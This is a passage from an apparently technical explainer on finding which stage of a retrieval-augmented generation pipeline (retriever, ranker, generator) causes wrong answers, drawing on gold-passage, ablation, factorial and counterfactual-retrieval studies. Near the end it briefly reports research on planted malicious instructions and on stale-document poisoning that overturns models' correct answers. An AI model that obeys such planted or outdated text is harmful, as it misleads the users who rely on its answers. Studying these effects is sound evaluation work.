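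No real stage is perfect, but in this example the stages rank in the same order with smaller improvements. Halving each stage's failure rate separately gives gains of 56, 56 and 64.

The calculation also assumes that newly found passages behave like those the retriever already finds, so the ranker keeps 80 percent of them and the generator reads 80 percent of those correctly. This is optimistic. A retriever often misses a passage because its wording is far from the question's, and a ranker may undervalue it for the same reason. Questions that are hard to search for may also be hard to answer. One retriever that Sourati and colleagues tested found 85.2 percent of gold pages when the evidence was on a single page, but 70.0 percent when it was spread over several. Questions with evidence on several pages may also require the generator to combine facts.

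Suppose the ranker keeps only half of the 200 newly found passages and the generator reads 60 percent of those correctly. That gives 60 right answers, plus 10 from the 100 questions whose passage the ranker dropped. The retriever's gain falls from 112 to 50. The generator's gain of 128 stays the same, because it involves no new passages.

An engineer with gold labels can avoid this assumption by adding the missing passages and running the ranker and generator on them. But this measures the effect of a perfect retriever rather than one she can install. A real change to the search usually brings in other passages along with the gold one, and answers can then get worse, as they did in Muthyam's test.

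### Why removing a stage answers a different question

*Ablation* means removing a stage, or replacing it with a trivial one, to see how much worse the system gets. Without its generator, the invented pipeline answers nothing, so the number of right answers falls from 548 to zero. If the generator were perfect, removing it would lower the number from 676 to zero. The loss is larger when the generator is better, so ablation measures how much a stage contributes rather than how much harm its faults do, which repair measures.

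In Sourati and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5, a current model, scored 21.4 percent with no pages, 74.9 percent with retrieved pages and 81.7 percent with gold pages. Removing the search would therefore lower the score by over 50 points, while perfecting it would raise the score by only about seven.

In *WorldFact-Bench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of experiment on one system that looks for factual errors in images. The system had to judge an original image and an altered copy separately, and scored only if it got both right, which it did for 18.46 percent of pairs.

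- Removing its running record of what it had checked caused the largest loss, down to 11.86 percent.
- Supplying the correct evidence gave the largest gain from any single piece of information, up to 50.02 percent.

The comparison isn't strict, because the removed parts and the supplied information don't correspond exactly. But an engineer who saw only the removal results might spend her time on the record, when finding and using evidence had far more room for improvement.

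Ablation reveals a fault in a stage when the system improves without it. *SciRet* (2026) took a ranker trained on general web-search data and tested it on scientific papers. On average, 40.4 percent of the top five passages were relevant with the ranker, compared with 60.0 percent without it. These figures measure the passages rather than the final answers, but they are good evidence that this ranker was doing harm.

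Removing a part can also leave a system too different from the original to be informative. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) does not remove the modules that check the evidence and refine the search, because the remaining system would resemble an existing competitor. It compares the full system with such competitors instead.

### Paying people to stand in for better components

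Gold labels supply a perfect output for a retriever, but many components have no such labels. Nushi and colleagues showed an early solution in the photo-captioning system described above. They paid people to correct the outputs of the detector that listed the words, the language model that wrote the captions and the ranker.

For each of 1,000 images, crowdworkers first rated the system's original caption. In other tasks, workers corrected one component's output. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers rate the new caption.

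| Component corrected | What the workers did | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.8% | |
| Detector | Added and removed objects and activities | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language model | Marked implausible or clumsy captions for removal, without seeing the image | 59.3% | $900 |
| Ranker | Picked up to three of the ten leading captions | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | All of the above, in order | 86.9% | $1,600 |

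Rating the captions cost another $250. The designers had not expected the ranker's lead. Nushi and colleagues attribute it to the ranker coming last, so that a better choice goes straight to the user, as with the generator in the invented pipeline. Correcting the language model was the most expensive fix and helped the least, because most captions with language mistakes had other problems too.

A better ranker could not help with 19.2 percent of the images, because most workers found no good caption among the ten. A ranker in a question-answering system has the same limit when the retriever misses the gold passage.

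The captioning system is now very old, so we can infer little about current models from its figures. The method still applies wherever people can read and correct the outputs passed between stages. Workers' corrections are probably better than the output of any component the designers could build soon, so Nushi and colleagues suggest using only some of the corrections to simulate a more realistic improvement.

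### Corrections that make the output worse

Correcting the word list made the caption worse for some photographs, including the one of the teddy bear in glasses described earlier. The language model had no access to the photographs and could only estimate which words were likely to go together. A correct list sometimes described an unlikely scene.

This was a particular problem for activities. Correcting only the objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 69.1 percent, but correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1 percent. That drop is just seven images in 1,000 and could be chance, but the corrections didn't help. The language model could produce captions such as "A woman holding an office" even when given the right activities.

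Other corrections had no effect. One photograph contained a guitar, but "guitar" was not in the system's vocabulary. In another, the word "horse" was on the list both before and after correction, but the language model assigned the scene too low a probability for the system to describe it.

A later component may also have adapted to an earlier one's mistakes, so that removing the mistakes upsets it. Retraining the later component seems the obvious remedy, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that it doesn't always work. They give several reasons:

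- The improvement may reduce errors that don't matter to the later component and increase errors that do.
- The later component may be too simple, or have too little training data, to use the better input.
- Two earlier components may have made opposite errors that the later one could use together, so correcting one of them destroys useful information.

Wu and colleagues found that improving one model in a system for self-driving cars made another perform worse. The first model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and the second used those estimates to detect cars. A new version of the first model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But when the car detector was retrained on the new estimates, its score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the new version was better at short distances but worse at long ones, and most of the cars were far away.

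The detector scored 68.06 with perfect distance estimates, so a substitution experiment would have correctly identified distance estimation as a promising stage to improve. An engineer who then made the estimates somewhat more accurate could still have made the system worse. A gain from perfecting a stage doesn't guarantee that a partial improvement will help.

Supplying correct information to one stage can make results worse in newer systems too. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers a retailer's questions by linking lookups in order tables, reviews and other records. Giving it the correct intermediate answers helped with most types of question but lowered accuracy from 56.1 to 46.9 percent on two-step questions answered from tables alone. In Chen and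 colleagues' image checker, naming the correct subject of the image lowered the score on the most direct checks from 25.29 to 22.64 percent, a difference of only about seven of 281 pairs.

Such cases affect both blame and repair plans. A corrected stage may have been faulty even if the answer stays wrong, because a later stage may have been unable to use the better input. The engineer would have to correct both stages together to find out.

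### Gold passages with current models

Several studies from 2026 supply the correct evidence to recent models and compare the results with those from ordinary search. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 questions about news articles, each requiring two to four facts. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) includes SciFact, a benchmark for checking scientific claims. The table also gives Choi and colleagues' result for their longest questions that combine tables and text.

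| Study | Generator | Accuracy with ordinary search | Accuracy with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9% | 81.7% |
| Sourati and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 80.2% |
| Banerjee and colleagues | GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* | GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 91.3% |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-oss-120B | 25.5% | 98.7% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that reading the evidence is not a bottleneck, while Sourati and colleagues find that it clearly is, even with much stronger models. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts as gold evidence. Choi and colleagues built their questions from single table cells and short snippets, so the generator may have little left to do once it has the evidence. Sourati and colleagues supplied images of whole pages, so the generator still had to find the right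 number in a chart or table.

They also tested this directly by adding hand-typed copies of the relevant tables to the gold pages. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 27.7 to 68.5 percent. Much of what looked like a generator fault was therefore a failure to read the table's layout. Converting tables to text before any questions arrive might fix that without replacing the generator.

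The comparison can also change more than one thing. With ordinary search, Banerjee and colleagues gave the models the ten best-matching short passages from 609 articles. In the gold condition, they gave the models every article that contained a needed fact, in full, plus 20 others. They warn that the gap is therefore not a clean comparison of the two approaches. The search found all the labelled facts for only 19 percent of the questions, yet GPT-5 got 60 percent right. Some facts must have been unnecessary, or the model knew or guessed the answer. The percentages are also rough because there were only 50 questions.

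Supplying only gold passages adds missing passages and also removes distracting ones. Sourati and colleagues separated these effects by looking at questions where the search had already found every gold page. On these questions, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did only slightly worse with the retrieved pages than with the gold pages, so most of their overall loss came from missing pages. The Gemini models still did much worse with the retrieved pages, often citing the right page but taking the wrong value from it. Anyone comparing only the overall scores would have attributed both groups' losses to the search.

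In the shop, the engineer could avoid this confusion by replacing only one of the six passages in the prompt with the sale terms.

Accuracy with gold evidence is not always an upper limit either. *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026) compared ordinary retrieval with guaranteed evidence at one context length and reported accuracy of 69.66 percent with ordinary retrieval and 67.42 percent with guaranteed evidence. The difference was not statistically significant, and small gaps can easily arise by chance. In Sourati and colleagues' test, the chart questions came from one-page documents, so ordinary search and gold pages gave the model the same page, but GPT-5.4's scores differed by 1.6 points.

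The errors that remain with gold evidence need inspecting before anyone replaces the generator. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) gave models the right case report for questions about unusual medical cases. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, more than 40 percent of the errors came from doing a different task than the question required, such as recommending several treatments together instead of the specific action in the report. Clearer instructions might correct some of these errors.

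Even a perfect search would gain little if the generator is a small model that fails to use the passages it receives. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined failures in which the model had been given the passage containing the answer. In these failures, a model with 7 billion parameters produced text unrelated to the passage 61 percent of the time and refused to answer 24 percent of the time.

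## Two legal studies that blame different stages

Supplying gold passages measures how much a perfect search would improve the answers, but an operator choosing among real products needs to know how much the answers change when she swaps one product for another. Two studies of legal question answering made such swaps and reached different conclusions. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) concluded that the retriever matters most. *Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) concluded that ranking matters most, and that retrieving more of the relevant law can even make answers worse.

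### Running every combination

Both studies used a *factorial design*, which tests every option for one stage with every option for the others. Suppose the shop with the invented 1,000-question pipeline is considering a new retriever and a new generator, each of which fails half as often as the current one. Testing every combination of old and new takes four runs.

| Right answers out of 1,000 | Current generator | New generator | Gain from the new generator |
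|---|---|---|---|
| Current retriever | 548 | 612 | +64 |
| New retriever | 604 | 676 | +72 |
| Gain from the new retriever | +56 | +64 | |

The *main effect* of a stage is the average gain from changing it, which is 60 answers for the retriever and 68 for the generator. Two changes have an *interaction* if the gain from one depends on the other. The new generator gains eight more answers with the new retriever than with the current one, because it receives the gold passage 720 times instead of 640.

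Some interaction of this kind is normal in a pipeline. If the gold passage reaches the generator with probability r, and the generator answers correctly with probability g when it has the passage and u when it doesn't, then

accuracy = r × g + (1 − r) × u

If u stays the same, the interaction is the change in r times the change in g. In the shop, that is 0.08 × 0.10, or eight questions in 1,000. When the products for either stage are close in quality, the interaction is too small for a small experiment to detect.

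Real components can interact much more strongly. *LRAGE* (2025) tested two language models on the criminal-law part of the Korean bar exam, with and without a search of Korean statutes and precedents. The search raised GPT-4o's score from 32.5 to 50.0 percent but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 27.5 to 12.5 percent. The average gain across the two models is about one point, so the search's main effect alone would hide both changes.

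Interactions also make separately measured gains unreliable. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) found three changes to the search that improved passage ranking by a total of 47 percent when their separate gains were added up. A pipeline that included all three improved by only 17 percent, probably because their effects partly overlapped. Rerankers also helped less when the retriever was already good.

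The drawback of a factorial design is its cost. Levy and colleagues had eight stages with two to five options each, which made 30,720 combinations. They ran 167 of these, as running all of them was estimated to cost over $600,000.

### A large effect from the retriever

Butler and Butler, who founded the legal AI company Isaacus, took 4,876 passages from a guide to criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Legal experts wrote 100 questions, each meant to require one particular passage. The experiment combined three embedding models with two language models. The embedding models turn text into vectors and so determine what the retriever finds. There was no ranker, and in the published code, Isaacus' *Legal RAG Bench*, the top five passages go straight to the generator.

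GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was correct and whether the retrieved passages supported it. Butler and Butler put the judge's accuracy at 99 percent after an internal review.

| Embedding model | Gold passage in top five | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Correct, average | Grounded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 94.0% | 95% | 97% |
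| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 76.5% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 74.0% | 92% | 82% |
| Average | 63.7% | 82.3% | 80.7% | 81.5% | 94.3% | 88.7% |

Switching the embedding model changed average correctness by up to 20 points, while switching the language model changed it by less than two points, which could easily be due to chance.

The generator's effect on groundedness depended on the embedding model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were more grounded than GPT-5.2's by nine and ten points with the two weaker embedding models, but not with Kanon 2. Butler and Butler suggest that GPT-5.2 may be more likely to hallucinate when the passages are irrelevant. If so, the choice of generator matters more when retrieval is poor.

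They found no interaction for correctness and concluded that gains from the two kinds of model add up. The experiment was too small to rule out an interaction. The share of gold passages found differed by about 34 points and the generators' correctness by about two, so the formula above predicts an interaction of less than one question in 100.

Butler and Butler's claim that retrieval sets a ceiling on performance is also doubtful, because in all six combinations the number of correct answers was higher than the number of prompts containing the gold passage. Text Embedding 3 Large missed the gold passage for 48 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro must have answered at least 25 of those correctly. Butler and Butler accept that other passages may have contained the answer. The model may also have known some of the law from training.

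### Hallucination or missed passage

Butler and Butler also sorted the errors, using a rule that checks groundedness first:

1. If the retrieved passages don't support the answer, the error is a hallucination, even if the answer happens to be correct.
2. If the answer is grounded but wrong and the gold passage is missing, it is a retrieval error.
3. If the answer is grounded but wrong and the gold passage is there, it is a reasoning error.

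They put hallucination first because a lawyer can't check an answer that no passage supports. But with this order, the label for a missed passage depends on what the generator does next. Suppose the shop's retriever misses the sale terms and finds only the general returns page.

| The assistant's answer | Legal RAG Bench | RAGEC |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, from the general page | Retrieval error | Retrieval error |
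| 21 days, which it made up | Hallucination | Retrieval error |
| 14 days, by a lucky guess | Hallucination | No error |

RAGEC, the classifier that sorts errors by following the gold passages, treats the first two answers alike. Leung and colleagues explicitly include made-up answers in their definition of missed retrieval, and the rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would also blame retrieval for both answers. On the same traces, an operator would count more generator faults under the *Legal RAG Bench* rule than under either of the others.

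The factorial results suggest that many of these hallucinations depend on the search. GPT-5.2 gave 18 ungrounded answers with Gemini Embedding 001 and three with Kanon 2. The sorting rule counts all 18 as hallucinations, even though changing only the embedding model cut the number by 15. Butler and Butler themselves say that failed retrieval triggers many hallucinations. But keeping the weaker embedding model and changing the generator to Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the number by ten, so the results don't rule out the generator as a cause.

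### A regression that favours the ranker

Kim and Lee used real questions from 1,039 complaints in which Korean citizens had asked the government to explain the law. They also collected the official replies and used the legal provisions cited in them as gold passages.

Each of three retrievers searched 41,389 passages from statutes and decrees and returned 200. One matched passages by meaning ("dense"), one by keywords ("sparse"), and one by both. A ranker, either off the shelf or fine-tuned on legal questions, then chose 20 of them, and either GPT-4o or EXAONE-3.5, a model specialised in Korean, wrote the answer. There were 12 combinations of retriever, ranker and generator.

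GPT-4o compared each answer with the official reply twice, once in each order. An answer counted as correct only if its conclusion and reasoning matched the official reply's in both comparisons. Between 11 and 14 percent of answers met this standard, compared with about 10 percent when the models had no passages.

To find out which stage mattered, Kim and Lee fitted a *logistic regression* for each combination. This estimates how the probability P of a correct answer changes with two measures of the search:

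log [P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × Recall@200 + β₂ × NDCG@20

Recall@200 is the share of gold provisions that the retriever found. NDCG@20 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the ranker puts the gold provisions near the top of its 20 results. A positive β means that a higher score is associated with better odds of a correct answer when the other score is held fixed.

The clearest result for GPT-4o came from the dense retriever with the fine-tuned ranker. Raising NDCG@20 from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 5.16, which would raise a 12 percent chance to 41 percent. The same increase in recall lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.27.

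The evidence is weaker when all 12 combinations are considered. For correct answers, the ranking coefficient was positive in 11 combinations but statistically significant in only three. The evidence was stronger for definite errors, which were significantly rarer with better ranking in eight combinations. The recall coefficient was negative in eight combinations but significant in only two. Kim and Lee nevertheless conclude that ranking is the dominant component and that retrieving too much overwhelms the generator.

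The pipeline's design makes that explanation of the recall result implausible. The generator always received 20 passages, no matter how many gold provisions the retriever found, so passages ranked 21 to 200 could not have overwhelmed it. If recall rises while the ranking score stays the same, the ranker has left out most of the extra provisions. The negative coefficients could therefore reflect lost provisions, harder questions or chance.

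The ranking result has a different weakness, because each regression compares questions rather than rankers. A clearly worded complaint that a single provision settles probably makes both ranking and answering easier. Kim and Lee show that good ranking and good answers are correlated, but they warn against reading the coefficients as causal.

Their factorial design offers a more direct test. Averaging their 12 published scores gives the main effect of each stage on correctness.

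| Stage | Average share of correct answers | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Dense 12.3%, combined 13.0%, sparse 13.5% | 1.2 points |
| Ranker | Off the shelf 12.8%, fine-tuned 13.0% | 0.2 points |
| Generator | EXAONE-3.5 12.6%, GPT-4o 13.2% | 0.6 points |

The ranker has the smallest effect of the three. Fine-tuning it improved the ranking most when it followed the sparse retriever, raising NDCG@20 from 0.138 to 0.211, but the share of correct answers fell with both generators.

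This doesn't show that ranking is unimportant, because the two rankers were usually too similar to test its effect. After the dense retriever, their scores were 0.216 and 0.229. Even if the odds ratio of 5.16 measured a true effect, a difference that small would add only about a quarter of a point to correctness. Between 43 and 61 percent of the judge's verdicts on answers written with passages were also inconclusive, which could hide small differences.

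### Errors labelled without the passages

For 52 to 56 percent of the complaints, depending on the retriever, the 200 results included none of the provisions the officials cited. Citizens described their problems in everyday words, while the statutes used technical terms. Under the earliest-fault rule, a wrong answer to one of these complaints would normally count against the retriever.

Yet the judge labelled about 72 percent of GPT-4o's errors as misinterpretation of the law and only about 27 percent as incorrect retrieval. Kim and Lee infer that better retrieval alone would not address GPT-4o's main source of failure.

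Their printed judging prompt contains the question and the two answers, but no retrieved passages. It defines incorrect retrieval as citing or relying on laws that are wrong, irrelevant or nonexistent. The judge could therefore check the laws named in the answer, but not whether the retriever had found them. If GPT-4o recalled the right tax provision from training and misapplied it, the judge would label the error a misinterpretation even if the search had missed that provision.

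The labels also vary when the search results are the same. With the combined retriever and the fine-tuned ranker, both generators received the same 20 passages for each complaint, but the judge attributed 26.5 percent of GPT-4o's errors to retrieval and 59.9 percent of EXAONE-3.5's. Some of this gap may arise because the two models failed on different complaints, but a label that depends so much on which model wrote the answer is poor evidence about the retriever.

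Some of the misinterpretation labels are probably right, since almost half of the complaints had a cited provision somewhere in the results. To find out how many are right, someone would have to check each label against the stored list of passages, as in the log procedure described earlier.

### The verdict depends on the products compared

Butler and Butler's result depends largely on one embedding model, Kanon 2. Without it, the two remaining embedding models differ by 2.5 points in average correctness, and the two language models differ by 1.5 points. Both differences are too small to mean much in a test of 100 questions.

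Butler and Butler had an interest in the result because, as they disclose, Isaacus makes Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark. They released the data and code, so anyone can rerun the test with other products.

They also wrote the questions to share as few words as possible with the gold passages. This makes the search harder and favors embedding models that match well by meaning. Kim and Lee's complaints show that real legal questions can be just as far from the wording of the law. But the shop's customers ask about "returns" and "sale items", words its policy also uses, so a better embedding model might help the shop much less.

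The two generators, by contrast, were both leading models when Butler and Butler tested them. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, a model with 7 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to only 14.6 percent of the questions it couldn't already answer, even when its passage contained the answer. If Butler and Butler had used such a model in place of GPT-5.2, the generator would probably have had the largest effect.

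The same thing happens in the invented pipeline. The retriever's main effect was 60 when the shop compared it with a better product. If the shop instead compares it with an old keyword search that finds the gold passage for only 400 questions, the retriever's main effect rises to 240 and the generator's falls to 48, even though the shop's own system hasn't changed.

An experiment can't measure the effect of a stage it doesn't vary. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) compared 96 versions of a system to find its most influential component, but left the ranker out of the analysis because every version used the same ranker setting. Butler and Butler's pipeline had no ranker, so their experiment can't show whether one would have moved lower-placed gold passages into the top five.

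Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, reached a different conclusion using a factorial design. Chong tested all 16 on/off combinations of four features, each on 24 questions about long public documents. Checking whether the finished answer was complete helped most. On a five-point scale, answers scored 4.31 with that check alone, 4.11 with the other three features together, and 3.60 with none.

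This doesn't contradict Butler and Butler, because they compared different embedding models and Chong compared additions to one basic search. The completeness check also searches again for anything the answer left out, so part of its gain may come from retrieval. Chong found almost identical average scores for two language models, 4.05 and 4.03, but chose models of similar ability, so the scores don't show that the choice of generator is unimportant in general.

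Even among the same products, the best performer can change as the document collection grows. Levy and colleagues found that one pipeline ranked passages best in collections of 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but another was best from 25,000 upwards. At 200,000 documents, the second pipeline scored 13.7 percent higher.

The conclusions of the two legal studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. Butler and Butler's best embedding model found far more gold passages than the others, and answers improved a great deal. Kim and Lee's retrievers all found between 29 and 32 percent of the gold provisions, so their experiment couldn't show how a much better retriever would affect the answers.

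Both studies found that the search often fails on legal questions before the generator runs. The labelled passage was missing from the top five for 14 to 48 percent of Butler and Butler's questions, and for more than half of the complaints, Kim and Lee's retrievers found nothing the officials had cited. In both studies, switching between the two generators changed average correctness by less than two points. An operator with a similar legal assistant has good reason to test a better retriever first, but neither study shows that the retriever or the ranker is to blame for a particular wrong answer.

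## Changing the passages behind a single answer

To explain one customer's wrong answer without changing any of the products, an engineer can use *counterfactual retrieval*, which means changing only the passages in the prompt, running the generator again and comparing the answers. This requires the exact stored prompt and the same version of the generator. If the system can search again before answering, a changed passage may also change the later searches, so the procedure below assumes a single search.

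### Rerunning one wrong answer

Each step starts from the original prompt, makes one change and runs the generator 20 times:

1. Change nothing, to learn how often the wrong answer comes back.
2. Put the gold passage in place of the lowest-ranked one. If it is already in the prompt, supply it alone.
3. Delete the passage that seems to have misled the generator.
4. Change the order of the passages.
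5. Remove all the passages.

Suppose the shop's ranker cut the sale terms, and the six passages in the prompt include the general returns page and an old gift guide that repeats its 30 days. The reruns might give these invented counts:

| Prompt | Answers 30 days | Answers 14 days | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Sale terms added | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| General returns page deleted | 17 | 0 | 3 |
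| Gift guide deleted | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Both deleted | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Order reversed | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| All passages removed | 5 | 1 | 14 |

Adding the sale terms corrects the answer, so under the but-for test, the ranker is at fault for cutting them. Deleting both of the other pages also stops the error, but the assistant then declines to answer. The customer still doesn't learn about the 14 days, so refusals need their own column.

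With 20 runs per prompt, small differences can't be distinguished from chance. A count of 18 has to fall to about 11 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Other patterns lead to other verdicts:

| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The unchanged prompt seldom gives the wrong answer again | The generator made an occasional error, and explaining it would take many more runs |
| Adding a missing gold passage corrects the answer | The search is to blame, and the log shows where it lost the passage |
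| The answer stays wrong with the gold passage alone | The generator misreads the passage, unless the passage itself is wrong |
| The gold passage was in the prompt, and moving it corrects the answer | The generator is too sensitive to order, though a better ranking could hide this |
| The gold passage was in the prompt, and deleting another passage corrects the answer | The ranker supplied a misleading passage and the generator followed it, so the verdict depends on what each should do |
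| The wrong answer is as common with no passages | The generator may have learned it in training, which needs a further check |

The further check matters because a model that can produce an answer unaided may still have taken it from the passages. To distinguish the two cases, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) took answers containing a figure, usually a year, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced the figure with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false figure, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

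Qwen2.5-7B could give the original figure without any passages for 220 of these answers, but it switched to the false figure in 191 of them after the edit. The rerun without passages would therefore have wrongly attributed most of the 220 answers to the model's memory. In the shop, the engineer could change 30 days to 35 on both pages and see whether the assistant answers 35.

The edit has to be thorough and believable. When Abbas and colleagues forgot to change the passages' titles, their count of answers from memory roughly doubled. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6 percent of cases when the false year was two to five years off, and in 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model they tested, with about 15 billion parameters, gave the passage's figure but added that the source seemed wrong.

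### Scoring each passage

The effect of a passage is the change in the probability of the wrong answer when the engineer removes it:

effect of passage i = P(wrong answer | all passages) − P(wrong answer | all passages except i)

In the shop, removing the general returns page has an effect of 18/20 − 17/20, or 0.05, and removing the gift guide has no effect. Removing both has an effect of 0.70. An engineer who tested one passage at a time would conclude that neither page mattered, because either page alone has nearly the same effect as both together.

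One real passage can also make up for the loss of another. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, gave GPT-5.2 five passages for each of 100 questions and deleted one, usually a passage the model reported using. Accuracy fell from 69 to 48 percent. They then took 51 questions for which the search had found at least two gold passages, and removed these separately and together for a smaller model, Qwen-3 8B. In about seven of the 51, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer fail. These passages supported right answers, but when two passages contain the same error, removing only one can likewise leave the answer unchanged.

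The remedy is to test combinations. Six passages have only 64 combinations, so 20 runs of each would take 1,280 short runs, which an engineer can afford for an important complaint. Longer prompts need a sample. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a widely used way of taking one:

1. Remove a random selection of the sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
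2. Calculate the probability P that the model would still produce its original answer.
3. Repeat for a few dozen random selections.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sources remain.

The linear model has the form

log [P / (1 − P)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if source i remains and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that source's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 random selections were enough to score 98 sentences. When researchers planted malicious instructions in the text, the method ranked them as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

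Removing passages at random detects some duplicates because it sometimes removes both. In the shop example, the general page's effect, averaged over prompts with and without the gift guide, is (0.05 + 0.70) / 2, or 0.375. The guide's average is 0.325. Both pages now get a substantial score, but a sum of separate weights still can't represent the fact that either page alone would have been enough.

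Newer methods mostly need less computation or less access to the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method needs the model's full output probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative that uses only the probabilities of individual tokens and works through commercial interfaces. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each part of the prompt on its own. The number of model runs this takes depends on the accuracy wanted, but not on the length of the prompt. Their guarantee assumes that the output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out, and they tested it on a model with only about a billion parameters. The method still measures only single removals, so it would miss the shop's two pages.

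These scores also can't reliably show whether an answer came from the passages. When Abbas and colleagues used ContextCite's scores to tell an answer from the model's memory apart from one based on the passages, they were right 50.7 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. They suggest that removing a passage weakens support for every possible answer at once, whereas changing a figure forces the model to choose between two answers.

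### When the generator follows a misleading passage

Suppose the prompt contained both the sale terms and the general returns page, and the assistant still answered 30 days. If deleting the general page corrects the answer, a ranker that left it out would have prevented the error. A generator that read the sale terms properly would also have prevented it. Both stages are therefore at fault under the but-for test. Under the earliest-fault rule, the ranker is at fault, but only if its job includes leaving out pages that don't apply.

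Few rankers are good at that job. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, told models to decline if a passage didn't contain the answer, then scored each irrelevant passage by how likely the model was to answer anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

Adding a reranker raised the average score of the irrelevant passages near the top of the list. These passages looked relevant enough for the reranker to rank them highly, and they also tended to mislead the generator. Reranking can still improve answers overall, as *IRB* found, because it also moves gold passages up.

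Adding a highly distracting passage to the gold one lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points in all seven models that Amiraz and colleagues tested. The models mostly agreed on which passages were distracting, so replacing the generator may not help much. But they differed widely on some passages. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and one passage described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a common wrong answer. That passage's distraction score was 1.00 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.04 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model named the wrong film even with the gold passage in its prompt.

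That error was clearly the generator's, because the passage stated that the claim was incorrect. A reasonable test is whether a careful reader could have avoided the error using only the prompt. If so, the generator is at fault for following the passage, even if a better ranker would have prevented the error. If not, the search or whoever maintains the documents is to blame.

The general returns page is true but doesn't apply to sale items. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, compared such passages with false ones that supported the same wrong answer. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and counted only the questions a model could answer correctly without passages. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

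| Misleading passage | Supplied alone | Supplied with the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about a different time, place or thing | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

Adding the gold passage nearly eliminated the errors caused by true but inapplicable passages. This supports blaming the search when the gold passage is missing, as in the shop's cut case. False passages often misled the models even with the gold passage present, especially when the false one came first. The error rate was 38.1 percent in that order and 3.9 percent when the gold passage came first, so changing the order is a useful test.

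The models had already learned the answers to these questions in training, but no model learned the shop's policy that way, so the shop's generator would have less basis for rejecting the general page.

The generators share the blame for many of these errors under the careful-reader test. Every inapplicable passage stated what it was about, but when Wang and colleagues asked the models directly, the models recognized only 62.4 percent of these passages as inapplicable. When such passages were supplied alone, instructing the models to use only applicable passages roughly halved the errors, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy even when the gold passage was present.

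Outdated documents are harder to judge because they once gave the right answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases of changed official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. An outdated document overturned 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's when the models were not told to trust it. Telling them to follow the document raised these figures to 66 and 75 percent. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

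They also asked the same question about the same document at two dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. Changing only the date made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B gave the appropriate answer at both dates in all 50 cases.

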